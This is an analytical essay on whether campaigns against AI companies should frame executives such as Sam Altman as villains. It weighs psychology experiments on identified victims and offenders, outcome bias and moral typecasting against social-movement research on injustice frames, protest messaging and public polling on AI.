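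An executive's open warning about danger is a good answer to an accusation of deceit, but a poor one to an accusation of recklessness. A driver who announces that he is about to jump the bridge still hasn't asked anyone's permission. The warning carries more weight if the executive then supports rules that would bind his own company, and less if Kayser-Bril is right that such warnings serve the industry's interests.

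Accusers should also be careful about what they claim an executive has admitted. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% risk estimate inside an AI company can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Such an estimate is weak evidence of the true risk. But the uncertainty is not much of an excuse, because someone who doesn't know how likely an action is to kill people shouldn't take it.

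### Which charges need a victim or an estimate

A company or executive can be charged with breaking a promise, or with acting without consent, before there is any victim. The first charge doesn't require an estimate of the risk. The second requires only rough agreement that the risk is too large to ignore, since nobody needs permission to run a risk as remote as the one from making toast.

Recklessness is harder to establish. If an executive has himself estimated that the risk is large, critics can rely on his figure without proving it correct. If the true risk turns out to be zero, he is blameworthy but has endangered nobody, like a man who pulls the trigger of an empty gun he believes is loaded. If an executive sincerely thinks the risk is tiny, critics can only accuse him of negligence, and they need their own estimate that a reasonable person in his position would have accepted. Critics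 also have to show that the benefits don't justify the risk, which is just as disputed.

Naming the companies as perpetrators is also difficult because the warnings concern something they have not yet done. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment" he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. PauseAI itself conceded in 2025 that the models of the time were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. A company could say that it still has plenty of time to stop. Its critics can reply that people are already in danger if the company intends to go ahead, or if its competitors are pushing it to. Whether the critics are right depends on how likely the companies are to stop in time, which is also disputed.

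Besides a guilty executive, Miller's claim about "all of our kids" therefore requires that the companies' present work already increases a real risk, and that McCarthy is right, against Thomson, that endangering people infringes their rights. A campaigner can call an executive reckless even if McCarthy is wrong, but calling him a perpetrator of extinction accuses him of something that has not happened.

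## Whether a named wrongdoer can arouse people as a victim does

A campaign that accuses Sam Altman because it has no victim to present relies on anger instead of sympathy. In Schelling's example, strangers pay for a six-year-old girl's operation because they feel sorry for her. People might be angry enough with a chief executive to give an evening, some money or a vote. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea, mostly with small sums of money and petty offences, and the results are much less encouraging than campaigners might hope.

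### Punishing a free-rider

The experiment most useful to campaigners grew out of earlier research on victims. In a 2003 study by Small and Loewenstein, participants could share money with others who had lost theirs. Participants knew nothing personal about these people, but they gave more if a draw had already settled who would get the money than if the draw was still to come. In a field study with a charity, people likewise donated more to help a family already selected from a list than one that would be selected later.

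The victims of an AI catastrophe are still undetermined, like the family nobody has selected yet, but anyone can find out who runs OpenAI. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) tested whether people also react more strongly to a wrongdoer who has already been determined. Participants could keep their money or share it with a group, which benefited everyone. Those who shared could then spend some of their own money to reduce the payout of someone who hadn't. Some were given a free-rider who had already been identified, and others one who had not. The identification told them nothing meaningful about the person.

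Participants punished the identified free-riders more. Blanke and Twardawski's *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* reports an effect size of f = 0.26, which is medium by the usual standards. This means roughly that if we picked one punisher from each group at random, the one facing an identified free-rider would be harsher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

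Participants also said they felt angrier at identified free-riders, and their anger statistically accounted for the harsher punishment. Small and Loewenstein proposed that people feel every emotion more strongly towards an identified person, including pity for a victim and anger at a cheat. This is plausible, but the anger was self-reported, and some participants may have described themselves as angry because they had decided to punish.

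The bigger problem for a campaign without victims is that the punishers in this game were victims themselves, having just lost money because of the free-riders. The experiment therefore shows that injured people react more strongly to an identified wrongdoer than to an unidentified one, but it did not test whether a wrongdoer can arouse people he hasn't injured. Both conditions also had a wrongdoer, so the experiment did not test whether people react more to a culprit than to a process such as an arms race, which is what a campaigner who uses villain framing wants to know.

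### Bystanders are kinder to a name

Later experiments, in which participants mostly judged offences that hadn't affected them, tended to find the opposite. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov expected people to punish an identified offender more, but participants in their 2009 study wanted to punish him less. *Law and Identifiability* (Lewinsohn-Zamir, Ritov and Kogut, 2017) found the same leniency towards identified people who had committed minor offences, such as dropping litter in a park or breaking a contract.

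*What's in a Name?* (Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, 2019), the largest test, reported three experiments on sexual harassment with 3,988 participants in total. Giving the accused just a first name made participants consider the person more credible, more moral and less to blame. Fewer participants thought that harassment had taken place, and support for acting against the accused fell. Victims gained nothing comparable from being identified, and women who were willing to disclose their names publicly fared worse than women who preferred to keep them private.

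This study is probably more relevant to AI campaigners than the free-rider game, because the facts of a harassment complaint are often disputed. Nobody in the game could doubt who had kept the money, but AI companies and their critics disagree about how large the risk is, whether the benefits justify it and whether anyone could stop. If naming an accused person makes people give them the benefit of the doubt, the effect will matter most when the facts are disputed.

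Blanke and Twardawski think the conflicting results depend on who is judging. A victim thinks mainly about the harm, and becomes angrier when there is a specific person to be angry with. A bystander thinks more about why the offender did it, and a name or face makes it easier to sympathise with the offender. A 2011 study by Tehila Kogut found a similar pattern. Participants who took the victim's perspective wanted to punish an identified offender more than an unidentified one, while those who took the offender's perspective wanted to punish him less. In a second experiment, participants who were assigned no perspective were also more lenient towards the identified offender.

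| Study | Who judged | Effect of identifying the offender | Size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, 2005 | People the offender had cost money | Harsher punishment | 0.52 |
| Kogut, 2011, second experiment | People with no assigned perspective | Milder punishment | 0.64 |
| Baron and Ritov, 2009 | Bystanders | Milder punishment | |
| Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues, 2017 | Bystanders | Milder punishment of minor offences | 0.20 |
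| Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir, 2019 | Bystanders | Less blame, less support for action | 0.24 |

(Cohen's d measures a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The values are double the f figures that Blanke and Twardawski list.)

The table fits their explanation, but they built the explanation to fit these studies, so the studies can't confirm it. The studies also differ in their offences and stakes, since Small and Loewenstein's participants spent real money.

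Blanke and Twardawski therefore designed an experiment to test the idea directly. They planned to recruit about 1,000 people online and have them read about a thief who grabs a backpack while its owner is locking up a bike, and whom the police catch soon afterwards. Half the participants would imagine that the backpack was theirs. Half would read only about "the offender", while the rest would see a name, an age and a photograph. The prediction is that the owner will want to punish the identified thief more, and the bystander will want to punish him less. Conry-Murray (2024), in *Punishing Offenders*, accepted the plan for a scheme that reviews studies before anyone collects data. No results appear to have followed. (The plan does contain statistics for 938 participants, but they are simulated, to show how the analysis would work.)

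It's unclear whether an AI campaign's audience are victims or bystanders. If the campaigners are right, everyone who hears them is in danger, but most listeners haven't been hurt and don't feel as if they have. On Blanke and Twardawski's account, naming Altman would make a frightened listener angrier and an unworried one more understanding. That would help a campaign rouse its own members but hurt it with strangers. Trazzi's warning to the November rally that everyone there could die would make sense as preparation for an accusation, because it encourages listeners to see themselves as victims.

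Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues also point out that legislators usually write rules for people they haven't identified, while judges rule on a particular person, so the two may treat the same conduct differently. Campaigners who want a law might get a sterner answer by asking what should happen to any company that knowingly risks a catastrophe than by asking what should happen to Dario Amodei. Nobody in these experiments judged an AI company, so this is a guess, but a campaign could test it cheaply.

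### How much a missing victim costs

Some campaigners look for a villain because they think a cause without victims starts at a large disadvantage. The classic evidence is *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), in which participants could donate part of their payment for a survey to a charity that fights hunger. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and others read statistics about millions of hungry people. Those who read about Rokia gave about twice as much. When the researchers explained this bias, participants gave less to Rokia but no more to the statistical victims. So telling people that they ought to care just as much about unnamed victims may only make them less generous.

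But this result did not hold up when Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study in a modified form in a 2024 paper. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, records the replication as a failure. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in people's responses, and the upper end of the confidence interval was only 0.3%.

A second classic experiment also failed to replicate. Kogut and Ritov (2005) reported that people would give more to an identified victim than to an unidentified one, but only when there was one victim, not a group. Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024) and found no advantage for the single identified victim.

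The rest of the literature does little to offset these failures. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments found that identifying a victim increased helping, but the correlation was only 0.05, which means identification accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in how much people helped. In one of its largest studies, with 12,802 participants, the correlation was 0.004. Maier and his co-authors reanalysed the same experiments and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results and leave out the rest. After correcting for it, they estimated a correlation of 0.002, and the data were about 15 times as likely if the average effect was zero as if it wasn't.

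The psychologist Gilad Feldman set out these figures when he reviewed Blanke and Twardawski's plan. He co-wrote the reanalysis and both failed replications, so much of the evidence against the effect comes from one research group. But Blanke and Twardawski also cite failed replications by other teams, going back to 2015. The effect may still exist under conditions that researchers haven't identified.

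A cause without identifiable victims may therefore be at a smaller disadvantage than Schelling's story suggests. But the failed replications don't show that victims are unimportant, because they compared named victims with unnamed ones, all of them real people in need. The victims of an AI catastrophe may never exist, which could discourage donors far more than not knowing their names. Real victims and their families can also testify, sue and run organisations, regardless of how strangers react to a photograph.

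The failures also weaken the case for villain framing. Small and Loewenstein presented their result about wrongdoers as the equivalent of the one about victims, and explained both by the same rule about emotion. If identifying a victim makes almost no difference, there is less reason to believe the rule, and the result about wrongdoers has to rest on its own evidence, which comes from rather few studies.

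Related research suggests that a very large number of victims may weaken an accusation. Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter McDonnell had people read about a fraud with either a few victims or many. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2010), those who read about few victims judged the crime more harshly and recommended a longer jail sentence. They also described in more detail the person they had been asked about, which the researchers took as a sign that a small group is easier to picture. Nordgren and McDonnell then examined ten years of American jury verdicts and found that juries ordered higher punitive damages when a defendant's negligence had harmed fewer people.

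The verdicts are useful evidence because they involve real penalties, although cases with many plaintiffs may differ from smaller ones in other ways. An accuser who says a company is endangering 8 billion people might be more effective talking about one family. But the proposed explanation again depends on victims being easier to picture, so the failed replications are a reason for caution here too.

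### Filling in the missing victim

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward argue in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014) that people understand wrongdoing as involving two parties, one who does wrong and one who suffers. Someone who perceives only a wrongdoer will tend to imagine a victim, a process they call dyadic completion. If they are right, a campaigner who convinces people that AI executives are doing wrong won't need to produce a victim.

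The first of their five studies bears most directly on absent victims. Participants said whether various acts had a victim. Some acts were plainly harmful, some were neutral, and some were acts that many people condemn although they seem to hurt nobody, such as certain private sexual acts. Participants tended to see victims even in the seemingly harmless wrongs, and more so when they had to answer quickly.

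The time pressure was meant to test a rival explanation from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who had argued that people react to such acts with disgust and only afterwards look for a victim to justify their reaction. If so, people in a hurry should have come up with fewer victims, because looking for one takes time. In the second and third studies, reading about harmless wrongs brought the idea of harm to mind without deliberate reasoning. In the last two, it made participants perceive more suffering.

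Some of Haidt's interviewees kept insisting that an act was wrong after conceding that it had hurt nobody, which is hard to explain if wrongness always comes with a victim. Gray's side can reply that the interviewees never really believed the act was harmless. But that reply invites the objection that the theory counts anything as harm if the person judging sees it that way. If so, it is difficult to imagine an observation that would refute it. Jesse Graham and Ravi Iyer complained that an earlier version of the theory was vague and sent its authors 44 questions asking for clarification.

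Even if the theory is true, it may not help a campaign against AI companies much. Gray's participants judged acts that most of them already thought wrong, whereas many people think building a better AI model is admirable, or at least ordinary. Dyadic completion starts only once someone perceives a wrong, so if people normally recognise a wrong by its victim, it may never start with AI. The studies also measured whether people perceived a victim or suffering, and joining a march on the victim's behalf takes much more than that.

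The audience might also imagine the wrong victims. A person who already resents AI companies could easily think of an artist whose work the companies copied, or a copywriter such as Hunter Glenn who lost his job, and never think about extinction. That would not harm a broad coalition such as Irreplaceable, but it would be a problem for a group that wants a treaty on superintelligence, since its supporters might be satisfied with compensation for artists.

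Dyadic completion can also start from the victim and lead people to look for a perpetrator, which favours causes that already have a victim. In a study published in 2010, Gray and Daniel Wegner told participants about a family whose valley flooded during a picnic. When no human had caused the flood, participants were more inclined to hold God responsible if the family drowned than if the water only ruined their lunch. This fits Jenni and Loewenstein's point that people assign blame more easily after a disaster than before it.

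### Villains, heroes and the wounded

Gray and Wegner had proposed a related idea in *Moral Typecasting* (2009). In seven studies, they found that people tend to sort others into those who act and those who are acted upon. Participants thought that people who do good or evil were less vulnerable to having either done to them, and that people on the receiving end were less capable of doing either. As a result, participants were even willing to inflict more pain on someone who did good deeds than on someone who did nothing in particular.

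If this applies to AI executives, their good works won't protect them from an accusation. A chief executive who promises to cure cancer is still someone who acts, and so still a suitable person to blame if things go wrong. Suffering would protect him better, since Gray and Wegner reported in a later paper, *To Escape Blame, Don't Be a Hero—Be a Victim* (2011), that people blame a wrongdoer less if he has been a victim himself.

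For example, Altman is the best-known person the campaigners accuse, but the firebomb attack that burned the gate of his family's home made him a victim. On this theory, people should now find it harder to see him as a culprit, even though the attack had no bearing on whether OpenAI's conduct was reckless. Campaigners therefore have a selfish reason to prevent violence as well as a moral one.

Typecasting also carries a risk for the target, because people who see an accused executive as less able to suffer may worry less about what their words or actions do to him. This differs from dehumanisation, because an audience can regard him as fully responsible and highly intelligent and still underestimate how much he can be hurt.

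### When nothing has gone wrong yet

*Nameless + Harmless = Blameless* (2010), by Francesca Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman, seems to threaten the strategy most directly. They report five laboratory studies in which people judged the same conduct as less unethical, and wanted to punish it less, when nobody could identify its victims and when it happened to turn out well. An AI company that has risked everyone's lives, so far without disaster, would benefit from both effects.

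I would put very little weight on this 2010 paper. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies any misconduct. Harvard's findings don't show that the 2010 paper's data are false, but a conclusion that depends on the paper would be fragile. The failed replications also make the part about unidentified victims look doubtful.

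The part about outcomes has much better support from other researchers. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told participants about a surgeon who decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants knew everything the surgeon had known, but they still rated his decision as worse if the patient died than if the patient recovered. Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias. Feldman's group, which had struggled to find the identifiable victim effect, repeated the experiment and found outcome bias.

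Fiery Cushman's *Crime and Punishment* (2008) found that people judge whether an act was wrong mostly by what the person believed and intended. The harm caused matters much more when they decide how much blame or punishment the person deserves. In a later game for real money, Cushman and colleagues let one player choose between dice that were more or less likely to give a second player a bad deal. The second player's response depended heavily on how the die fell, and much less on which die the first player had chosen.

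This may explain why campaigners find executives' own predictions so useful. When a chief executive says that AI could kill everyone, the quotation is evidence of what he believes, and people judge whether conduct is wrong by what the person believed. A campaign could therefore persuade many people that the companies are acting wrongly even if few of them want anyone punished. That would be a serious obstacle for Stop AI, which wants OpenAI shut down, but it would matter less to a group that only wants a law to stop the conduct.

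People also show less outcome bias when they see both outcomes at once. In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery asked participants to compare a careless person who caused harm with an equally careless one who didn't. Most blamed the two equally. A campaigner can set up a similar comparison by describing the same decision with and without a catastrophe, or by comparing a drunk driver who gets home safely with one who crashes. This seems a more promising way to make up for the lack of a victim than insulting the wrongdoer.

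An AI catastrophe also differs from Baron and Hershey's operation because nobody knows the outcome yet. This could hurt campaigners, because people may treat each new model that doesn't kill anyone as a successful operation. Even if each release carried a small risk, a long run of safe ones would be quite likely, and the public would probably think better of the companies after each one.

### From a stolen backpack to an AI company

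The offenders in most of these experiments are individuals, whereas campaigners often accuse a company. *Corporations Are Cyborgs* (Rai and Diermeier, 2015) found that organisations can arouse anger but little sympathy, because people think of them as able to plan but unable to feel. Bystanders who are lenient towards a thief with a first name and a photograph may therefore be less lenient towards OpenAI. If so, campaigners who name the company but not its executive would still arouse most of the anger without most of the pity.

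In the laboratory, a name makes a stranger slightly less anonymous. Altman is already famous, so his name reminds people of interviews, products and lawsuits, and many of them formed an opinion of him long ago. A campaign that names him also tells its audience what he is supposed to have done. That information might easily have a larger effect than identification itself, which the experimenters tried to study without telling people anything else about the person.

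The kind of harm also differs. A stolen backpack is gone, and everyone agrees that the thief had no right to it. The AI companies are accused of creating a risk of harm, the size of which is disputed, through legal work that millions of customers pay for. I expect this to make people more lenient than they were in the experiments, because they can doubt both that there is a danger and that anyone has done wrong.

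Punishing a free-rider was also easy, because a participant only had to give up a little money and could be sure that the other person would lose some. Somebody who is angry with Google DeepMind can join a march but will probably see no result for months, if ever. We may therefore learn very little about how many people would march by measuring how much they want to punish an offender in an experiment.

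The experiments on victims mostly measure helping and those on offenders mostly measure punishment, so they can't show whether a wrongdoer arouses people *as much as* a victim does. A campaign group could find out more by printing four versions of the same leaflet about AI. The first would describe a person whom AI has already harmed, the second would accuse an executive by name, the third his company, and the fourth would blame the race between companies. Volunteers could hand them out at random, with a different sign-up link on each version, and the group could count how many people each version brought to its next meeting.

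## Whether a specific target brings people out

Most people who are angry with an AI company will never march against it. They may doubt that a march would change anything, know nobody else who is going, or have a sick child at home. The American sociologist William Gamson studied what brings people out anyway. In his 1995 essay *Constructing Social Protest*, Gamson (2016) argues that movements offer people indignation at an injustice, confidence that they can change it together, and a sense of who "we" and "they" are.

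Gamson uses the term "injustice frame" for an account of a problem that arouses moral anger by tracing harm to human actors with motives. People may feel hard done by when rain spoils their parade, but they have nobody to be angry with, so they make the best of it. If they think somebody's malice or selfishness has made them suffer, they will almost certainly be angry. Gamson says the culprit can be a corporation, and that greed or indifference can be enough to provoke indignation. On this theory, a campaign against OpenAI doesn't need to attack Sam Altman or show that anyone there wants people dead.

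Gamson assumes, though, that the culprits have helped cause some harm, and nobody has yet suffered an AI catastrophe. Campaigners therefore have to convince people that imposing a risk is itself an injury, which philosophers dispute.

The companies usually defend themselves by saying they are caught in a race, and Gamson thinks this sort of explanation dampens anger. According to him, people who want to prevent an injustice frame can blame something with no actor in it, such as "the system" or human nature. If that fails, they can direct the anger at an outsider. An executive who says that competition leaves him no choice, and that China will win if America slows down, does both, even if he sincerely believes it. But Gamson thinks people can still be indignant with someone whose choices are limited by pressure from others, as long as he plays some part in the wrong. The demand for a conditional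 pause fits this theory well.

### Who "we" are

Naming an opponent also helps people act together, apart from any anger it causes. Some campaigns define "we" as all of humanity and fight an abstraction such as hunger, war or pollution. Gamson calls this an aggregate frame and thinks it leaves people feeling individually responsible, but with nobody whose conduct they could change together. Warnings about extinction easily become aggregate frames, since everyone would die, including the executives. Accusing the companies separates the people taking the risk from the people who have to live with it.

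According to Polletta and Chen (2011), the usual advice to movements is to present a clear "we", who suffer the injustice, and an obvious "they", who are responsible for it. AI campaigns can easily supply the "they", but the "we" is harder because a shared danger doesn't automatically make people feel like a group. Gamson cites experiments in which Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder varied how much television news coverage of civil rights, Social Security and unemployment people saw, then asked them to name the country's most important problems. Coverage of civil rights had a particularly strong effect on black viewers' answers, and coverage of Social Security on elderly viewers' answers, but coverage of unemployment affected the unemployed no more than people with jobs.

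Iyengar and Kinder suspected that black and elderly viewers saw the problem as their group's as well as their own, but that unemployed viewers saw it only as their own. If that is right, having real victims wouldn't by itself bring people out, because even those who lose their jobs to AI may not come to think of themselves as a group that could march.

### A concrete target can be the wrong one

Gamson also warns that people who focus on a culprit may overlook the conditions that produced the problem and waste their anger on someone who is merely easy to blame. As Fisher (1997) explains, people need a target to develop an injustice frame, but they don't need to identify the cause correctly. A large turnout against Altman would therefore not be evidence that he was the right person to accuse.

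Gamson's remedy is to choose targets who are connected to the larger forces and can affect them. By that test, Altman is a reasonable target for demands to make a conditional promise or lobby for a treaty, but a poor target for demands to end the race. Legislators might be better targets because they could bind all the companies in their country at once, though most are much less famous.

News coverage makes it more tempting to choose the wrong target. Reporters tell stories about people, which helps an accuser, but Gamson says these stories often end with the system getting rid of its "rotten apples", after which the audience's indignation subsides. If OpenAI replaced its chief executive after a scandal, for example, it would still be racing Anthropic.

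Iyengar tested a related effect by changing the format of television reports. Some viewers saw a report about a particular case or event, while others saw one about general conditions and statistics. Those who saw the particular case were less likely to hold public officials responsible for the problem or for solving it. Iyengar didn't test stories about villains, but his result should worry campaigners who want a law, because months of stories about Altman's character could put less pressure on legislators than duller stories about the absence of rules.

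A blameworthy company with plenty of victims doesn't guarantee coverage. In 1969 the conglomerate Lykes bought Youngstown Sheet and Tube, an Ohio steelmaker. It used the steelmaker's income to service its debts and buy other businesses rather than to modernise. In September 1977 it announced it would close its largest mill in the area and lay off 4,100 people. Local clergy and steelworkers tried to buy the plant, and thousands of residents pledged their savings. Gamson examined two weeks of commentary in fifty newspapers, three television networks and three newsmagazines, and found no mention of the effort. National commentators blamed the industry's troubles on the Japanese and on health and safety rules, but not on the steel companies' own decisions to disinvest.

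People can also be angry with someone other than the party they blame. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, describe a survey in which Dutch farmers blamed the European Union for their difficulties but directed their anger at the Dutch government or at politics in general. Someone could similarly blame Google DeepMind for endangering humanity but direct his anger at the council that approved a data centre near his house.

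### Protest against nuclear risks

Of the subjects Gamson studied, nuclear power is probably the closest comparison to AI, because people mostly argued about what might happen. For his 1992 account of injustice frames, he listened to about forty groups of people without college degrees discuss nuclear power, affirmative action, troubled industries and the Arab–Israeli conflict. All of the groups knew something of the public debate on each subject, and on some they relied on it almost entirely. He also studied the media and found that injustice frames were prominent in coverage of affirmative action but barely visible in coverage of nuclear power.

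Despite this, the anti-nuclear movement became well known. Gamson thinks the media helped the movement more than they hindered it, because coverage of one protest gave the next town a model to copy and showed officials what to expect if they ordered a new reactor. So a movement against a risk can apparently grow even when few news stories are about wrongdoers.

*The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* (2001) gives injustice a larger role. In its account, changes in financial and energy markets threatened the American nuclear industry in the early 1970s, and the industry's political supporters defended it. Their defence exposed who held power, gave opponents a visible target and created a shared sense of injustice, which led to the protests. This doesn't contradict Gamson's findings about the media, since activists can see an injustice that newspapers ignore. The account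 also suggests that an industry can make itself a target by going into politics. The AI companies' backers may have done so with Leading the Future, which gives campaigners something current to object to.

Nuclear protesters also had the advantage that a reactor is a building in a particular place. In 1977 the Clamshell Alliance occupied a reactor site at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Television covered the occupation as a fight between the protesters and the state's governor, Meldrim Thomson, and paid little attention to nuclear power itself. All three networks showed people with backpacks playing Frisbee. Gamson notes that a hostile viewer could see them as frivolous flower children and a friendly one as caring young people. A named opponent therefore helped the protesters get on television but didn't get their argument covered. Marchers against AI companies had the same trouble with local television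 in September 2026.

The campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1980s is an even closer parallel to AI, because its members wanted to prevent a war that might kill almost everyone. They never agreed on a culprit, and Benford and Snow report bitter quarrels over whether to blame the United States, the Soviet Union, the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology or a decline in morality. The movement still drew huge crowds, including about a million people in New York in June 1982. But it did have victims to point to, because survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki could describe what had happened.

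Benford also found that when activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, they felt less able to do anything about it. They coped by appealing to duty. AI campaigners who say that everyone could be dead within a few years risk the same loss of hope. A specific target may help here, even without stirring up hatred, because getting Demis Hassabis to make a particular promise is much less daunting than preventing extinction.

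Benford and Snow find injustice frames in most movements for political or economic change, a category that includes the campaigns against AI companies. They reject Gamson's broader claim that every movement's message includes such a frame, and doubt that many religious and self-help movements need one.

### What protesters repeat

The best direct evidence on specific targets comes from *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (2016), by the political scientist Pauline Ketelaars. She studied 29 street demonstrations held in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. Sixteen were against austerity, and the rest concerned the environment, discrimination or democracy. Researchers handed out more than 20,000 questionnaires at the protests, and about 30% of recipients posted them back.

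Ketelaars wanted to know which of the organisers' arguments the protesters shared. She and her colleagues divided the demonstrations' official texts into 583 claims about the problem, who was to blame and what to do about it. They then read the answers of 5,495 protesters who had explained in their own words why they came, whom or what they blamed and what should happen next. In her terms, a claim resonated to the extent that protesters made it too, whether or not they used the organisers' words.

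Protesters were much more likely to repeat an accusation if it had a specific target. The table gives the study's average for each type of target. The last column applies those categories to AI and is not part of the study.

| What the organisers blamed | Examples from the demonstrations | Protesters who blamed it too | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abstract cause | Privatisation; the economic system | 13% | The race |
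| A general actor | Banks; rich countries | 22% | AI companies |
| A specific person or organisation | Geert Wilders; the Tories | 35% | OpenAI; Sam Altman |

These figures adjust for differences between the demonstrations, such as subject and country. They are encouraging for villain framing and for a broken-promise narrative, which has to name the company that made the promise. They don't show that naming an executive works better than naming the company, because Ketelaars put people and organisations in the same category.

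Protesters were also more likely to repeat claims about everyday life, such as the cost of studying or a threat to people's jobs. On average, 13% of them repeated such a claim, compared with 7% for more remote or technical claims. This is a disadvantage for a campaign about superintelligence, which hardly anyone encounters in daily life. The environmental organisers had the same disadvantage. Only 18% of their claims about problems and remedies concerned everyday life, compared with 61% for the organisers of the austerity protests.

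Two Dutch student demonstrations allow a closer comparison, since they had mostly the same organisers and opposed the same cuts. In Amsterdam in May 2010, the organisers blamed the government and politics in general, and talked a lot about the knowledge economy. In The Hague eight months later, they also blamed a particular party and the politician Halbe Zijlstra, and said more about students' own lives. The organisers' average claim resonated with 12.5% of protesters in The Hague and 8.7% in Amsterdam, but their claims about blame resonated with 24% and 22%. Naming Zijlstra seems to have made very little difference. The protest in The Hague was also larger, but that could easily be because a new government had taken office in between.

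A more serious limit for campaigners is that the study can't show that a specific target brought people to a demonstration, because everyone who answered had already come to one. Ketelaars points out that they may have held the same views before the organisers wrote anything. A protester who has always disliked the Tories, for example, will name them when asked who is to blame. She also studied only large, peaceful and fairly successful protests, so she couldn't compare them with campaigns that named a culprit and failed.

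Ketelaars expects the same arguments to appeal to people who stay at home, reasoning that claims which don't appeal to protesters probably won't appeal to anyone else. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that whatever appeals to protesters will appeal to other people. In the laboratory, bystanders often became more lenient when they learned an offender's name. Also, many of the culprits Ketelaars studied were governments or ministers, who could have granted the protesters' demands themselves, whereas no AI company can grant a demand for a treaty.

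### Climate messages with an opponent

Climate campaigners have faced the choice between blaming a process and naming a culprit for much longer than AI campaigners have. The Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* says progressive environmentalists blame climate change on "rapacious and conspiratorial corporations", and rejects that view. Experimenters can separately test whether such messages work by showing people different versions.

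The results differ by political leaning. Daily Kos' *Doctor's Orders* (2023) describes a test of messages about the harm that climate change does to people's health. Some versions also named an opponent of climate action, such as politicians who take money from fossil-fuel companies. Conservatives who read about an opponent supported climate policies more, whichever opponent it was. Moderates hardly changed, and among liberals the message worked less well when it blamed politicians. Perhaps liberals already agreed with the policies and found the attack needlessly partisan. Daily Kos is a partisan site that favors naming villains, so its enthusiasm for the result deserves some caution, but it had no obvious reason to invent a finding that the tactic was less effective with liberals.

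More general attacks on elites seem to do climate policy little harm with the American public. But dislike of big business can make people oppose regulation as well as support it. In a nationally representative survey experiment, Americans who read that large companies cope easily with climate rules while small ones struggle supported the rules less than people who read that the heaviest polluters would bear the cost, and less than people who read neither account. Similarly, a voter who has learned to hate OpenAI may oppose a licensing law if its critics tell him that OpenAI can afford the licence and a start-up can't.

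Researchers who use the Narrative Policy Framework study political arguments as stories, with a setting, a plot, a moral and characters such as heroes, villains and victims. Much of this work describes the stories without testing their effects. For example, Gupta, Ripberger and colleagues used the framework to map what supporters and opponents of nuclear energy in the United States said on Twitter. Their study shows how well each side's story held together, but not whether portraying someone as a villain persuaded anyone.

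Michael Jones tested the effect of such stories in a 2014 experiment on climate change and found that heroes were particularly important. Readers who liked a story's hero were more receptive to its account of the danger. If that holds for AI, campaigners may have been focusing on the villain when they should have focused on the hero. Jacob Coxon, who quit his job at Anthropic to warn the public, is a plausible hero, and many people volunteered for PauseAI around the time he resigned.

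### Anger at AI and support for limits

A campaign that accuses AI companies has a receptive audience in one sense, because many people already dislike what the companies make. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 31% of Generation Z said AI made them angry, up from 22%, while the share who were excited fell from 36% to 22%. Stanford University's AI Index, published the next month, reported that 73% of AI experts but only 23% of the public expected AI to have a good long-term effect on jobs. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%.

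None of these questions was about extinction. The New Republic attributes much of the hostility to a weak job market, rising electricity bills and the impression that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing AI on everyone. It says executives who talk about AI exterminating humanity are ignoring what worries ordinary Americans. That fits Ketelaars's finding about everyday life, and it means a crowd outside OpenAI may be there because of electricity bills rather than extinction.

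People can also distrust the companies without believing that anyone can restrain them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Gamson thinks people need to believe that acting together would change something. Those who distrust both the companies and the government may lack that belief and stay home, even if they agree with every accusation a campaigner makes.

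Support for limits on the most advanced AI is high when pollsters ask about it directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for such limits, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It reported that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was shown to be safe and controllable. The institute has an interest in the result, and respondents can agree with a statement without having to act on it. But if the figure is even roughly right, campaigners need to convince people that limits are possible and urgent more than that they are a good idea. Making people angrier with Altman might make limits seem more urgent, but it wouldn't show that a treaty could work.

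Blaming the whole industry can also hide disagreements that matter for regulation. The New Republic reports that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect AI developers from liability for large-scale harm, while Anthropic opposed it. A campaigner who wanted to defeat that bill would do better to name OpenAI than to denounce AI companies in general.

### Confrontational groups and their neighbours

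A group can also affect turnout and support for other groups. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this radical flank effect in 2022 with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. People supported the moderates more when the radical group used extreme tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison and were easier to identify with.

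Radical demands didn't have this effect without radical tactics, and villain framing is a harsh message rather than a tactic. The experiments suggest that Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI look more reasonable, but they give no reason to think that calling researchers evil, as Geoffrey Miller recommends, would do the same.

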